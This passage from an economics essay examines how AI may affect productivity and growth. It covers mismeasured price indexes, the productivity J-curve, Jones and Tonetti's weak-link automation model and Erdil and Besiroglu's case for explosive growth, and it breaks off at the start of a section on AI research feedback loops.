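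Hardware price indexes have problems too. Byrne and colleagues argued that the official index for microprocessors had substantially understated recent price declines. Intel had stopped cutting the prices of old chips when better ones appeared, so matched-model indexes, which track the price of the same chip over time, showed little change. The same economists later estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell by more than 40% a year between 2009 and 2013, compared with less than 10% in the official index.

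Correcting that index would change total productivity much less than these numbers suggest, because computer makers buy most chips as components. If the statistics understated the quality of chips, they also understated chipmakers' productivity and correspondingly overstated the productivity of computer makers, who had received better components than the statistics showed.

AI has made software prices harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reports that they have risen recently, perhaps partly because developers have added AI features. If a subscription costs 10% more and the AI features are worth the extra money, its quality-adjusted price has not risen. A price index that misses the improvement will treat the 10% increase as inflation rather than as growth in real software output.

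### Benefits that GDP leaves out

A free search engine enters GDP only indirectly, through the advertising that pays for it. Some economists therefore suspect that computers have made people much better off in ways that the statistics don't measure.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers tried to measure this benefit in online experiments published in 2019. They asked each person to choose between keeping a service and giving it up for a payment, which varied from person to person. The median value of the service is the payment that half of the people would accept. For Facebook, the researchers carried out some of the choices and paid those participants only after they had stayed off the site for a month. The median value was about $48 a month in 2016 and $38 in 2017.

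They also asked hypothetical questions about whole categories of service. The median person wanted about $17,500 to go without search engines for a year, $8,400 for email, $3,600 for digital maps and $320 for social media. These answers need caution, because Facebook alone, at $38 a month, comes to more than $450 a year, well above the figure for all social media. The two experiments used different people and methods, and those differences evidently affect the results a great deal. The figure for search engines is also the payment someone would want for giving them up while colleagues and competitors kept them, and few people could afford to pay that much to keep them.

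Even a very large benefit raises growth only while it is increasing. If free services are worth $5,000 to each person this year and $5,000 next year, they add nothing to growth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues later calculated that counting Facebook's benefits would have raised annual US growth since 2004 by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points. That's a lot for one website, but far less than the 1.5-point drop in productivity growth.

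In a similar estimate for generative AI, Collis and Brynjolfsson found in 2025 that American users would want $98 on average to give it up for a month. With 82 million users, this implies a benefit of about $97 billion a year, or 0.3% of GDP. The estimate is more informative about consumers than about firms, whose gains from AI should eventually appear in their sales or costs.

Syverson tested in 2017 whether unmeasured benefits could explain the slowdown in productivity growth after 2004. He calculated that annual US output would have been about $3 trillion higher if productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace. The largest estimate he could find of the internet's unmeasured benefits was less than a third of that. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more IT.

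Byrne, Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf corrected the price indexes in 2016 and found that this made the measured slowdown in labor productivity slightly worse. Measurement errors in hardware were already large before 2004, when the United States still made more of its own equipment, so the corrections raised measured growth more in the boom years than afterwards.

These studies are consistent with large unmeasured benefits, especially to people's leisure, but they rule out unmeasured growth in production large enough to have kept productivity growing at its 1995–2004 pace.

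### The productivity J-curve

Statistics can also be misleading about timing. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns ten of them to clean up records and design procedures for a new computer system. Its sales fall by 10% while its hours stay the same, so its measured productivity falls by 10%. Those ten employees are building something valuable, but the national accounts usually don't count such procedures as investment, although they would count a warehouse.

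When the new system works, the ten employees return to their ordinary jobs and sales jump. The statistics then overstate the improvement because they omit the asset that produced it. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Syverson call this dip and recovery the *productivity J-curve*. If firms devote a constant share of their work to such projects, the early understatement and the later overstatement roughly cancel, so the mismeasurement is greatest when a new technology is spreading.

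"The Productivity J-Curve" (2021) estimated that, after adjusting for the intangible investment that accompanied hardware and software, US TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official data. If the gap opened over thirty years, true TFP growth was about half a point a year faster than measured TFP growth. That is a large correction, but the paper inferred intangible investment from how highly the stock market valued firms with more computers, and investors can be too optimistic.

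A J-curve could explain disappointing data about AI, but low measured productivity today isn't evidence of one, because it is the same for a firm whose AI project will pay off in five years as for a firm whose project will fail. Better evidence would be records of how much time employees spend on reorganization and whether the firms that spend the most time on it later grow faster.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

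In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for early signs that information technology was about to make economic growth explode. He reasoned that this could happen if computers and software could increasingly replace other inputs. As computing got cheaper, it would then make up a growing share of the economy, until its rapid growth dominated overall growth.

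An economy approaching a singularity, where growth becomes explosive, should show signs of it long beforehand. Productivity growth should accelerate, capital should earn a rising share of income, and IT should make up a rising share of capital. Nordhaus ran seven tests of this kind on US data, and five gave evidence against an approaching singularity. Productivity growth, for example, was not accelerating. Capital's share of income and IT's share of capital were both rising, but so slowly that extrapolating them put a singularity around the end of this century or later.

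Nordhaus's data end before generative AI, and his tests would give little warning if software suddenly became able to replace far more workers, because they extrapolate slow trends. But economists can easily repeat the tests, and one of the series, labor's share of output, has since moved further in the direction he was looking for. In the nonfarm business sector, it fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). This is weak evidence about AI, though, because the decline began decades before ChatGPT and economists also attribute it to causes such as firms' growing market power.

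### Brains and brawn

Growiec and colleagues think economists should divide the economy into *hardware* and *software* rather than capital and labor. Hardware performs physical actions and consists of machines, computing equipment and people's physical labor. Software provides the instructions and consists of computer programs and people's mental work. A forklift can therefore replace a porter, and a program can replace a clerk, but hardware and software are useless without each other.

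They applied this framework to US data from 1968 to 2019. Machines' share of hardware and programs' share of software both rose, and software as a whole grew consistently faster than hardware. Growth in human capital, the skills and knowledge of workers, contributed most to GDP growth, followed by growth in programs. In ordinary growth accounting, the contribution of programs is much smaller, and for most of the period it is below that of computer hardware.

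The new ranking comes partly from the model's assumptions. Growiec and colleagues assume that technology progresses only in software and at a steady rate. Their "software" also includes all the mental work of educated people, so its fast growth does not mean that computer programs became more useful at the same pace.

Still, their division is useful because the most important question for AI is how much of the thinking programs can do. As long as people have to do most of it, the supply of software in this broad sense can't grow much faster than the number and education of workers. If programs could do all of it, the supply could grow as fast as computing power. Growiec and colleagues expect this to happen eventually and to make economic growth roughly ten times faster. The historical data provide no test of that forecast, because people did most of the thinking throughout those fifty years.

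### AI in the productivity figures

US productivity is growing faster again. Output per hour in the nonfarm business sector rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Since the end of 2019, output per hour has grown by 2.2% a year, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle.

*Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation* (Li, 2026) compares the recent figures with those from the computer boom. Its TFP figures exclude changes in *utilization*, which is how intensively firms use their existing workers and machines. A factory that adds a night shift produces more with the same machines, but its technology has not improved.

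| Annual growth, US business sector | 1996–2004 | 2005–2022 | 2023 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output per hour | 3.3% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| TFP, adjusted for utilization | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.7% |

Growth in output per hour has risen by a full percentage point, but TFP growth has risen by only 0.2 points. More capital and higher utilization together contributed 1.3 points a year, nearly twice as much as between 2005 and 2022. TFP growth looks even weaker in the most recent data. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) puts it at 1.1% over the four quarters to mid-2026 before adjusting for utilization, and at −0.4% after. Technology almost certainly did not get worse that year. The adjustment is an estimate, and four quarters are too few to average out its errors.

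Some of the extra capital is data centers. When a cloud company fills a building with servers, their contribution in growth accounting is their income share multiplied by their growth, so the AI boom can raise measured labor productivity before AI has made any customer more efficient. TFP is a better indicator of improvements among users, and it has barely changed so far.

The timing of the pickup and the industries involved also give little evidence that AI caused it. Carollo and colleagues conclude that the pickup mostly predates the spread of generative AI, although they think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity. Li found that, among the industries that adopted AI fastest, professional services had increased its contribution to growth since before the pandemic by more than any other industry, but information, finance and education had not increased theirs.

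*Firm Data on AI* by Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Nine in ten reported no productivity gain from AI. The average reported gain over the previous three years was 0.29%, or about 0.1% a year, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026).

For the next three years, the executives expected a gain of 1.4%, nearly five times as large. American executives expected 2.3%, while American employees expected 0.9%. These forecasts are guesses about a technology that most of the executives use lightly, for about an hour and a half a week on average. Even the American executives' forecast amounts to less than 0.8 percentage points of extra growth a year, which would be a large gain compared with those from past technologies but far from explosive growth.

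The gain that executives have reported from AI so far is too small to detect in national data. Quarterly growth in output per hour ranged from an annual rate of 0.1% to 4.6% in the year to mid-2026, and in March the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its estimate of growth over the whole business cycle from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. That revision was twice as large as the reported effect of AI. An extra half a point a year, roughly what executives in the four countries expect, would take several years to distinguish from an ordinary period of strong growth. AI cannot already be adding several points a year, because total productivity growth is only a little above 2%.

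Recent productivity data would probably look much the same if a boom were just starting. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?*, published in May 2026, finds no strong evidence of a new era but notes that labor productivity and TFP also gave mixed signals in the early 1990s, before the computer surge. In 1994, Oliner and Sichel used some of the best data then available and published their doubts about a big pickup, which began about a year later.

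## How much total output rises when one input becomes nearly free

Growth accounting measures what an input adds as it improves by some percentage each year. But AI could make one input, most obviously software, so cheap that people can have as much of it as they want. Jones told Stanford business school alumni in May 2026 that software accounts for about 2% of US GDP, so infinite software would make the country just 2% richer.

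A delivery company with unlimited software could plan perfect routes, but it would still need vans, fuel and drivers. Jones calls such limits weak links. The idea comes from a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the O-rings of the space shuttle *Challenger*. These rubber seals turned brittle in the cold and failed, destroying the shuttle in 1986, and better engines or computers could not have made up for their failure.

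### Deriving the 2%

Let X be the quantity of software, Z the quantity of everything else and Y total output. Economists often assume that they are related by

Y^ρ = a × X^ρ + b × Z^ρ, where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

The constants a and b reflect how important each input is, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that software accounts for a share s of output, and that its quantity grows by a factor of A while everything else stays fixed. Dividing the new output by the old gives

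G = (1 − s + s × A^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ)

This is the formula that Demirer and colleagues used to describe how extra code turns into releases. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero as software becomes unlimited. What remains is

G = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

With s = 2% and σ = 0.5, output is multiplied by 1 ÷ 0.98, a rise of about 2%. At that value of σ, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with shares of output in place of shares of time. The table shows how many times larger output becomes for other values.

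| Share of output made unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005× | 1.009× | 1.02× | 1.08× |
| 33% | 1.11× | 1.19× | 1.5× | 5.1× |
| 50% | 1.19× | 1.35× | 2× | 16× |

Jones's published examples fit different columns. His 2% for software requires σ = 0.5. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), the paper behind his talk, uses 0.3 as its main value, which would make the gain 0.9%. Jones's essay in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* calculates that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labor, equal to half of all inputs, according to Conversable Economist (2026). That fits σ = 0.2, at which unlimited software would add only 0.5%. An earlier version apparently put the gain from cognitive labor at roughly 50%, a figure that *The Compounding Fail* repeats. That fits σ = 0.5 with cognitive labor as one-third of inputs.

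All these gains are small for an unlimited supply of software, but 19% and 50% are very different forecasts. The choice of σ matters even more when σ is close to 1. With a 2% share, unlimited software raises output by 20% at σ = 0.9 and makes it 7.4 times as large at σ = 0.99. At σ = 1, output has no ceiling.

Jones and Tonetti consider it absurd that infinite software would produce infinite output. This is a good argument against σ = 1, but it doesn't help choose between 0.3 and 0.9. For that, they rely on estimates of how easily firms substitute machines for workers. That elasticity is about 0.3 in a review of many studies, and 0.4–0.5 and 0.5–0.7 in two recent papers. Jones and Tonetti treat all of these as upper limits on σ because some of the observed substitution comes from firms giving new tasks to machines. If so, 0.3 is reasonable for a fixed list of tasks but too low for a forecast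 in which the list can change.

### Small improvements and large ones

For small improvements σ hardly matters. In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed that, in an economy with competitive markets,

growth of total output ≈ s × growth of productivity in one industry

This result is Hulten's theorem. Strictly, s is the industry's sales divided by GDP, which is larger than the industry's share of value added when it buys a lot from other industries. If software has a 2% share and becomes 10% more productive, total output rises by about 0.2%. The calculation requires no other information about the economy.

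The theorem is an approximation that becomes less accurate as the improvement grows. A tenfold improvement is a 900% rise, and multiplying that by 2% would give an 18% gain, which is far too high. The usual remedy is to work with logarithms, which gives an output multiple of 10^0.02, or a 4.7% gain. That answer is exact only when σ is 1.

| Improvement in software (2% share) | Gain if σ = 1 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.2 |
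|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.19% | 0.18% | 0.16% |
| 2× | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 10× | 4.7% | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| 1,000× | 15% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 2.0% | 0.5% |

A tenfold improvement in software brings nine-tenths of the gain from unlimited software if σ = 0.5, and a doubling is enough if σ = 0.2. If either value is right, exponential improvement beyond that point adds little to output.

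By the same formula, at σ = 0.5, an economy that lost nine-tenths of its software would lose 15% of its output, about eight times what it would gain from having ten times as much. Jones applies the same reasoning to AI. He thinks its dangers could arrive sooner than its benefits, since a criminal who uses AI to hack the financial system, for example, needs to break only one link.

### Baumol's cost disease

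Hulten's theorem fails for large changes because software's share of spending changes too. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, software's price would have to fall about a hundredfold relative to other goods before buyers wanted ten times as much of it, and its share of spending would fall from 2% to 0.2%.

Spending therefore shifts towards whatever improves slowly. William Baumol and William Bowen described this in the 1960s, using the example of a string quartet. Performing one takes as many musicians and as many minutes as it did in Beethoven's day. Musicians' pay must still keep up with pay in other jobs, or they would leave, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*. Where people cannot easily replace the slow-improving services, those services take up a growing share of total spending, and the growth rate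 of the whole economy moves towards theirs.

In *AI and Economic Growth*, a talk at the San Francisco Fed, Jones (2025) says growth is constrained by "what's essential and yet hard to improve". Suppose the quantity of software doubles every year, starting from a 2% share, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5. Total output rises by 1.0% in the first year, 0.5% in the second and 0.25% in the third. The gains keep halving each year and add up to only about 2%, even if software keeps doubling forever.

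### What happens to the displaced workers?

Jones's calculation holds everything outside software fixed. But if software cost nothing to make, programmers could do other work. If they and their equipment were as productive elsewhere, the output of everything else would rise by about 2%, and the total gain at σ = 0.5 would double to about 4%.

The difference is small for software but large for cognitive work in general. Jones and Tonetti note that workers receive about two-thirds of GDP and suppose that half of this pays for tasks that AI could do on a computer. If AI did these tasks without limit, GDP would rise by 19% under their formula at σ = 0.3 (they print 18%). This figure assumes that all the accountants, lawyers and analysts would then be idle.

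If these people instead moved into the remaining jobs, doubling the labor there while the stock of machines stayed the same, the gain would rise from 19% to 48%. It would be lower than 48% in the first years, because an accountant can't become an electrician overnight and many would never be as good as existing electricians. In the long run, the gain would still exceed 19% if displaced people found any useful work.

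### Software's share can change

The formula's result depends even more on what counts as software. Jones and Tonetti take their 2% from the publishing industries, which made up just under 1.7% of GDP in 2021. That category includes book and newspaper publishers and leaves out software that companies write for their own use. Correcting for both might roughly double the share, but the gain in total output would still be small.

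The correction is much larger if software includes human thinking, as it does for Growiec and colleagues. On that view, an AI system that can reason makes existing programs cheaper and also competes for all the income that now pays for thinking, which is at least a third of GDP on Jones and Tonetti's figures.

By Byrne and colleagues' accounting, software added 10% to American output per hour between 1974 and 2012. That is five times the gain Jones's formula allows for unlimited software today, even though software made up a smaller share of the economy in 1974. The two numbers aren't fully comparable, because businesses paid for the software in the first and get it for nothing in the second. Even so, the gap is hard to explain unless software kept spreading to new tasks.

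Computers' share of income gives a similar result. It fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, which Jones and Tonetti take as evidence that σ is below 1. But if σ were 0.5 and computers had kept doing the same tasks, a thousandfold rise in computing relative to output would have cut the share to a thousandth of its old level. The actual decline fits a σ of about 0.95, at which unlimited software would raise output by 47%.

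Jones and Tonetti can reconcile this with a low σ because, in their model, computers keep taking over tasks from people, which supports computers' share. But the 2% is then only the gain from perfecting what software does now, and most forecasts of a large effect from AI assume that AI will do other things.

### A model of automation

Jones and Tonetti model how the set of automated tasks grows. They build on Aghion, Jones and Jones, who treated AI as the latest stage of automation but took the pace of automation as given. In the newer model, production requires a fixed set of tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. Within each task, however, a machine can completely replace a worker, and firms use whichever is cheaper.

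Suppose a person can do a task for $20, while a machine costs more but gets 4% cheaper every year. The firm switches when the machine's cost falls to $20, so at first it saves nothing. Ten years later the machine does the task for about $13, saving the firm about $7. Automation raises productivity in this model because it moves tasks from people to machines, which improve much faster at any given task.

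Jones and Tonetti derive a simple equation from this:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

Baseline growth covers people getting better at their tasks and any other source of efficiency. For American private business between 1950 and 2023, TFP grew by 1.2% a year and capital received 35% of income on average. They estimate that baseline growth was at most −0.1% a year and the gap between machines and people was at least 3.6 percentage points. They point out that a college graduate without a computer today is probably not much better at writing essays than one in 1950.

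They then estimate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Capital's share of income in 2023 would have been almost nothing instead of 42%, because machines would have kept getting cheaper while doing the same few tasks. TFP growth would have been at least 87% lower. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed at least 57% of later growth in car manufacturing, and freezing it in 1950 would have removed at least 28% in farming.

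This result is the paper's best argument for weak links, since perfecting the machines of 1950 would have added little to output, as the formula predicts. It is also the best argument against reading much into the 2%, because most growth came from using machines for tasks they had not done before.

### How ChatGPT measured automation

The calculation requires the share of tasks that machines do, which no statistical agency publishes. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each sector since 1950 and estimate how far each one was automated in different years. By these estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in American business in 1950, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

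Language models can produce a precise percentage for almost any question, including ones that historians have never studied. The instructions for car manufacturing tell the model to consider "the fraction of farms" that had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the instructions for agriculture. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called their use of ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. They plan to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times to measure the error.

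The robustness checks show that the result depends heavily on ChatGPT's history of automation. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the estimated gap between machines and people shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and baseline growth explains nearly everything. The choice of σ matters less. Freezing automation would have removed at least 57% of TFP growth at σ = 0.1 and at least 134% at σ = 0.5, meaning that productivity would have fallen. The 87% estimate is therefore credible only if ChatGPT's history is roughly right, and nobody has yet checked it against an independent one.

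### Two simulated futures

In their projections, Jones and Tonetti let the economy spend part of its output on research. New ideas improve machines quickly and people slowly, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They call this feedback a flywheel, and weak links slow it down.

One simulation assumes that machines keep improving at the pace seen across American business, 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. The other, which Jones calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", assumes that machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, where the gap was 9.5 points a year. The results have changed from version to version.

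| Simulated result | January 2026 | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History continues: income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| History continues: income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Like computers: growth in 2040 | – | 9.6% | 13% |
| Like computers: income in 2040, relative to trend | – | 2.4× | 3.2× |

The trend continues steady growth of about 2% a year. The two scenarios differ far more than the versions do. If history continues, AI makes Americans about 15% richer by 2060 than they would be without it, which few people would call a transformation. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, growth passes the loose threshold of 10% a year before 2040.

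The dates in the fast scenario can be misleading. It has the economy growing by 4.7% a year from the start and by 7.3% in 2030, far faster than the US economy has actually grown. The scenario describes what would happen after machines of every kind began to improve as fast as computers did, and most machines have not begun to improve that fast. Excavators, for example, have not become thousands of times better since 1990.

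Long-run growth depends on whether any task always needs a person. Jones and Tonetti mention comforting a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten. If 3% of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which they assume people improve. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the history scenario of March, these futures look the same for 75 years, so we could not tell from the next few decades of data which one was coming.

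*Past Automation and Future AI* (Balsinde, 2026), which summarizes a talk the two economists gave in February, reports that full automation would produce infinite income in about two centuries. A month later, the computer-like scenario produced it before 2060. No economy can have infinite income, so the phrase means only that the model breaks down. But changing one assumption, the speed at which machines improve, moved the date by well over a century.

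The slower scenario is also close to a tipping point. Its long-run growth rate in one of the cases, where the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, is

g = Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth and Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. With n at 1% and their estimate of Φ = 0.95, growth would eventually reach 19% a year. With Φ = 0.90 it would reach 9%, and with Φ above 1 it would explode. Data on past automation cannot pin down Φ that closely, so the gradual start is a firmer result than anything the model predicts for the next century.

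In his slides from February, Jones nevertheless expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020.

### Can people strengthen the weak links?

Coey objects that the model spreads innovation across all tasks, whereas inventors would concentrate on the bottlenecks, where the rewards are greatest. Inventors do have this incentive. If better methods let people improve at the last human tasks by 2% a year instead of 0.5%, the model's long-run growth with permanent weak links would also be 2%.

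But businesses have always had this incentive. Anyone who could have doubled the productivity of nurses or builders would have become very rich, yet Jones and Tonetti's baseline growth since 1950 is still about zero. Their accounting also assumes that firms automate tasks with high labor costs first, so their figures already include some of the effect of targeting bottlenecks. Coey's point would change the forecast only if AI made research on bottlenecks more successful as well as more attractive.

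He is more convincing when he questions the assumption that either a person or a machine does each task. In practice, people often work with AI. A nurse whose paperwork takes half as long can see more patients, even if no machine can do her job. In the model's terms, this strengthens the weak link. If AI did all cognitive work without limit, output would rise by 19% at σ = 0.3. A 25% improvement in the remaining tasks would then add another 25%, more than the gain from unlimited cognitive work.

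Jones and Tonetti would describe the nurse's job as several tasks, some of which AI does. The disagreement is therefore partly about labels, but the labels affect the result. Dividing work into finer tasks means AI can take over more of them completely, which gives people more time for the rest.

New products are harder to fit into the model because it has a fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions as new ways of doing old tasks. Farmers, for example, have always tilled the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and plow, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti warn that when tasks are weak links, a longer list of essential tasks could even reduce output. They also tried a version in which inventors create new varieties of goods, and report that it is much more complicated but makes many of the same predictions.

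Some inventions remove a weak link. A video call can replace a business trip, and it needs no aircraft, pilot or hotel. Even if the call is counted as a new way of "meeting a client", software has replaced several tasks that looked physical. If AI leads to many products like this, economists' estimates of σ from existing products will be too low. Nobody can measure that in advance, and the flat downloads of AI-written apps suggest that useful new products are harder to think of than to program.

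### Digital workers and robots

Coey's most ambitious suggestion is to add *digital labor* as a third kind of worker, alongside people and ordinary machines. Digital labor could do each task, and companies could expand it by investing in AI, so the supply of workers would no longer depend on population growth.

Digital workers who accumulate through investment are a type of capital, and the model already lets capital replace people, so adding them changes the mathematics less than it seems to. Their effect on total output depends on which tasks they can do. A million copies of an excellent programmer would reduce the price of programming but wouldn't change the work of a kindergarten. If digital workers can do 95% of tasks without limit and the other 5% stay fixed, output becomes 3.6 times as large at σ = 0.3, which is an enormous but finite gain.

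Peter McCluskey, of the blog Bayesian Investor, thinks machines will soon be able to do the other 5% too. He argues that robot software can now learn about as well as people can, leaving mostly ordinary hardware engineering. He expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade, and the economy to grow by at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a change.

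McCluskey bases the forecast partly on METR's time horizons, which he thinks will generalize to physical tasks. That is a large extrapolation, because METR's tasks take place on a computer and factories would still have to build the robots. He also says that Jones and Tonetti's model would produce his forecast if it used his assumptions, but he doesn't run the model.

His claim that σ "ceases to matter" once human labor is no longer the weak link is also too strong, because the formula applies to any scarce input. McCluskey accepts that limits such as energy would remain, and Conversable Economist adds land and natural resources. If inputs worth 5% of output could not expand at all while everything else became unlimited, the ceiling would again be 3.6 times today's output. An economy growing by 30% a year would reach it in about five years.

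Energy differs from a kindergarten teacher's attention because robots could build more power plants. Once machines can expand the supply of a scarce input, that input grows along with everything else, and a low σ no longer implies slow growth. Land and planning permission would still be scarce, though.

Jones and Tonetti come closest to an answer in the March version of their paper, which appeared 18 days after Coey's post and added the computer-like scenario. This version allows for a break with the past, as both critics wanted. But it still has a single stock of ideas that improves every task, so it cannot represent research aimed at one bottleneck, or AI that improves AI faster than it improves tractors.

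## Whether AI differs from earlier software: replacing workers and speeding up research

The strongest reason not to predict AI's effects from the history of apps is that AI might do a worker's whole job. Most software so far has only made workers faster. If a firm with one accountant buys ten copies of an accounting program, it still has only one accountant. If an AI system could do the accountant's whole job, ten copies would do the work of ten accountants, and the firm could pay for more copies out of its profits.

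In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu call an input *accumulable* if people can get more of it by investing. Machines, buildings and computers are accumulable, but human labor is not, because investment can't double the number of adults by next year. They accept that electricity, cars and computers left the growth rate at about 2%, and they would expect the same of cheap fusion power. They think AI would be different only if it could do most or all human work at low cost. The flat downloads of AI-written apps are weak evidence about that case, because the AI sped up only one step of a job that people still directed.

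### Why growth could accelerate

A simple production function shows the argument step by step:

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

Here Y is output, A is technology, L is labor and K is capital. If the capital stock doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 23% (2^0.3 ≈ 1.23). The economy then has 23% more to invest but twice as many machines to maintain, so investment alone cannot sustain growth.

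Now suppose that AI can do all the work, so investment can supply labor too. Doubling both L and K doubles output, which doubles the amount available to invest. The economy can then keep growing at a constant rate even if nobody invents anything.

Digital workers could also do research, which is what would make growth accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which implies that doubling research effort eventually improves technology by about 25% (a factor of 2^0.32). Let β be the sum of the exponents on all inputs that investment can supply. If those inputs and research effort all double, output grows by a factor of 2^(β + 0.32). Growth accelerates if that factor exceeds 2, which requires β above 0.68.

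| What investment can supply | β | Output when it doubles | Growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines | 0.30 | 1.54× | Falls |
| Machines and half of all labor | 0.65 | 1.96× | Falls slowly |
| Machines and 54% of all labor | 0.68 | 2× | Stays constant |
| Machines and all labor | 1.00 | 2.5× | Rises |

The middle rows assume that no human task is a bottleneck (σ = 1). World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model that makes the same assumption, and in it automating just 13% of tasks is enough for explosive growth. With bottlenecks, extra digital workers add less and less, and growth trails off unless AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The last row is therefore much more robust than the thresholds above it.

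### What a digital worker would cost

Erdil and Besiroglu also ask how fast an economy could grow if technology never improved but firms could keep adding digital workers. By their calculation, growth would exceed 30% a year if

cost of one digital worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10 ÷ 7)

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. They estimate the cost from the computing power of the human brain, which they put at about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At the hardware prices they used, that much computing costs about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest 20% of its output, which is normal for a Western country.

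The brain estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. If it is ten times too low, each digital worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything it produced. Hardware prices halve about every two and a half years, so eight years of progress would bring the cost back to about $15,000. But that covers only the hardware for thinking. An industrial robot for a task such as spot welding costs about $100,000, and if every digital worker needed one, the required investment rate would be 83%.

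Each copy also needs a computer to run on. Erdil estimated that all of Nvidia's data-center chips could do about 4 × 10²¹ calculations a second at the end of 2024, enough for only four million digital workers. If that capacity tripled every year, the number of digital workers it could run would pass the US labor force of 165 million in about three and a half years.

He is less optimistic about what each chip can do. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation and less than ten times faster at tasks that require many steps and decisions. If their advantage keeps shrinking as AI takes on harder work, the first systems that can replace a worker may cost about as much as the worker. As of early 2025, AI companies earned about $10,000 a year per high-end chip in use, roughly the world's average income per person. That figure had not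 grown since ChatGPT's launch, although the models had improved enormously.

### Which objections are serious

Even partial automation could temporarily speed up growth. If AI could do unlimited amounts of 90% of tasks, output would rise tenfold at σ = 0.5, or a hundredfold if all the displaced workers and equipment moved to the remaining tasks. A hundredfold rise within 17 years would require annual growth above 30% in at least some of those years.

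Erdil and Besiroglu examine nine possible obstacles to explosive growth and judge each one unlikely to prevent it. They take slow automation more seriously than most of the others. If full automation multiplied output by 10,000 but took 80 years, growth would average 12% a year. They expect full automation to take 30 to 40 years at most, and the same increase over 35 years would average 30% a year.

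Regulation could also slow AI down, since large data centers are hard to hide and a law could require human supervision in courts and hospitals. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such limits would last. Between the 1780s and 1840s, England banned the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers to keep its industrial technology to itself, but smugglers defeated the bans. This example shows how hard it is to stop a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about whether a government can stop its own hospitals from using one.

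Energy use could rise about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and cities cover only 1.5% of habitable land. Growth would therefore not soon reach a physical limit on energy or land, but a new power plant also needs a site, a permit and years of construction.

Erdil and Besiroglu are more specific about when unreliable AI could hold back growth than they are about any other objection. If people had to keep doing 25% of tasks because nobody could trust AI with them, and σ were one-third, output would rise only eightfold. They concede that this could plausibly prevent explosive growth.

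Even if each of the nine objections is unlikely to be decisive, it can be likely that at least one is. If each had a 10% chance and they were independent, that likelihood would be 61%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections are correlated, because very capable AI would help to overcome most of them. They consider it unreasonable to put the chance of explosive growth below 20% if AI can do most or all tasks. Their models support that conditional claim fairly well but provide no evidence that AI will become able to do those tasks.

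### The research feedback loop

AI might automate AI research long before it automates the rest of the economy. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report for the research organization Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while hardware stayed fixed. Better software would allow the same chips to run more automated researchers, who would improve the software further. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work. If this feedback outweighs the diminishing returns, progress keeps accelerating, a process they call a *software intelligence explosion*.

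The outcome depends on a parameter called r:

r = doublings of software efficiency ÷ doublings of cumulative research effort

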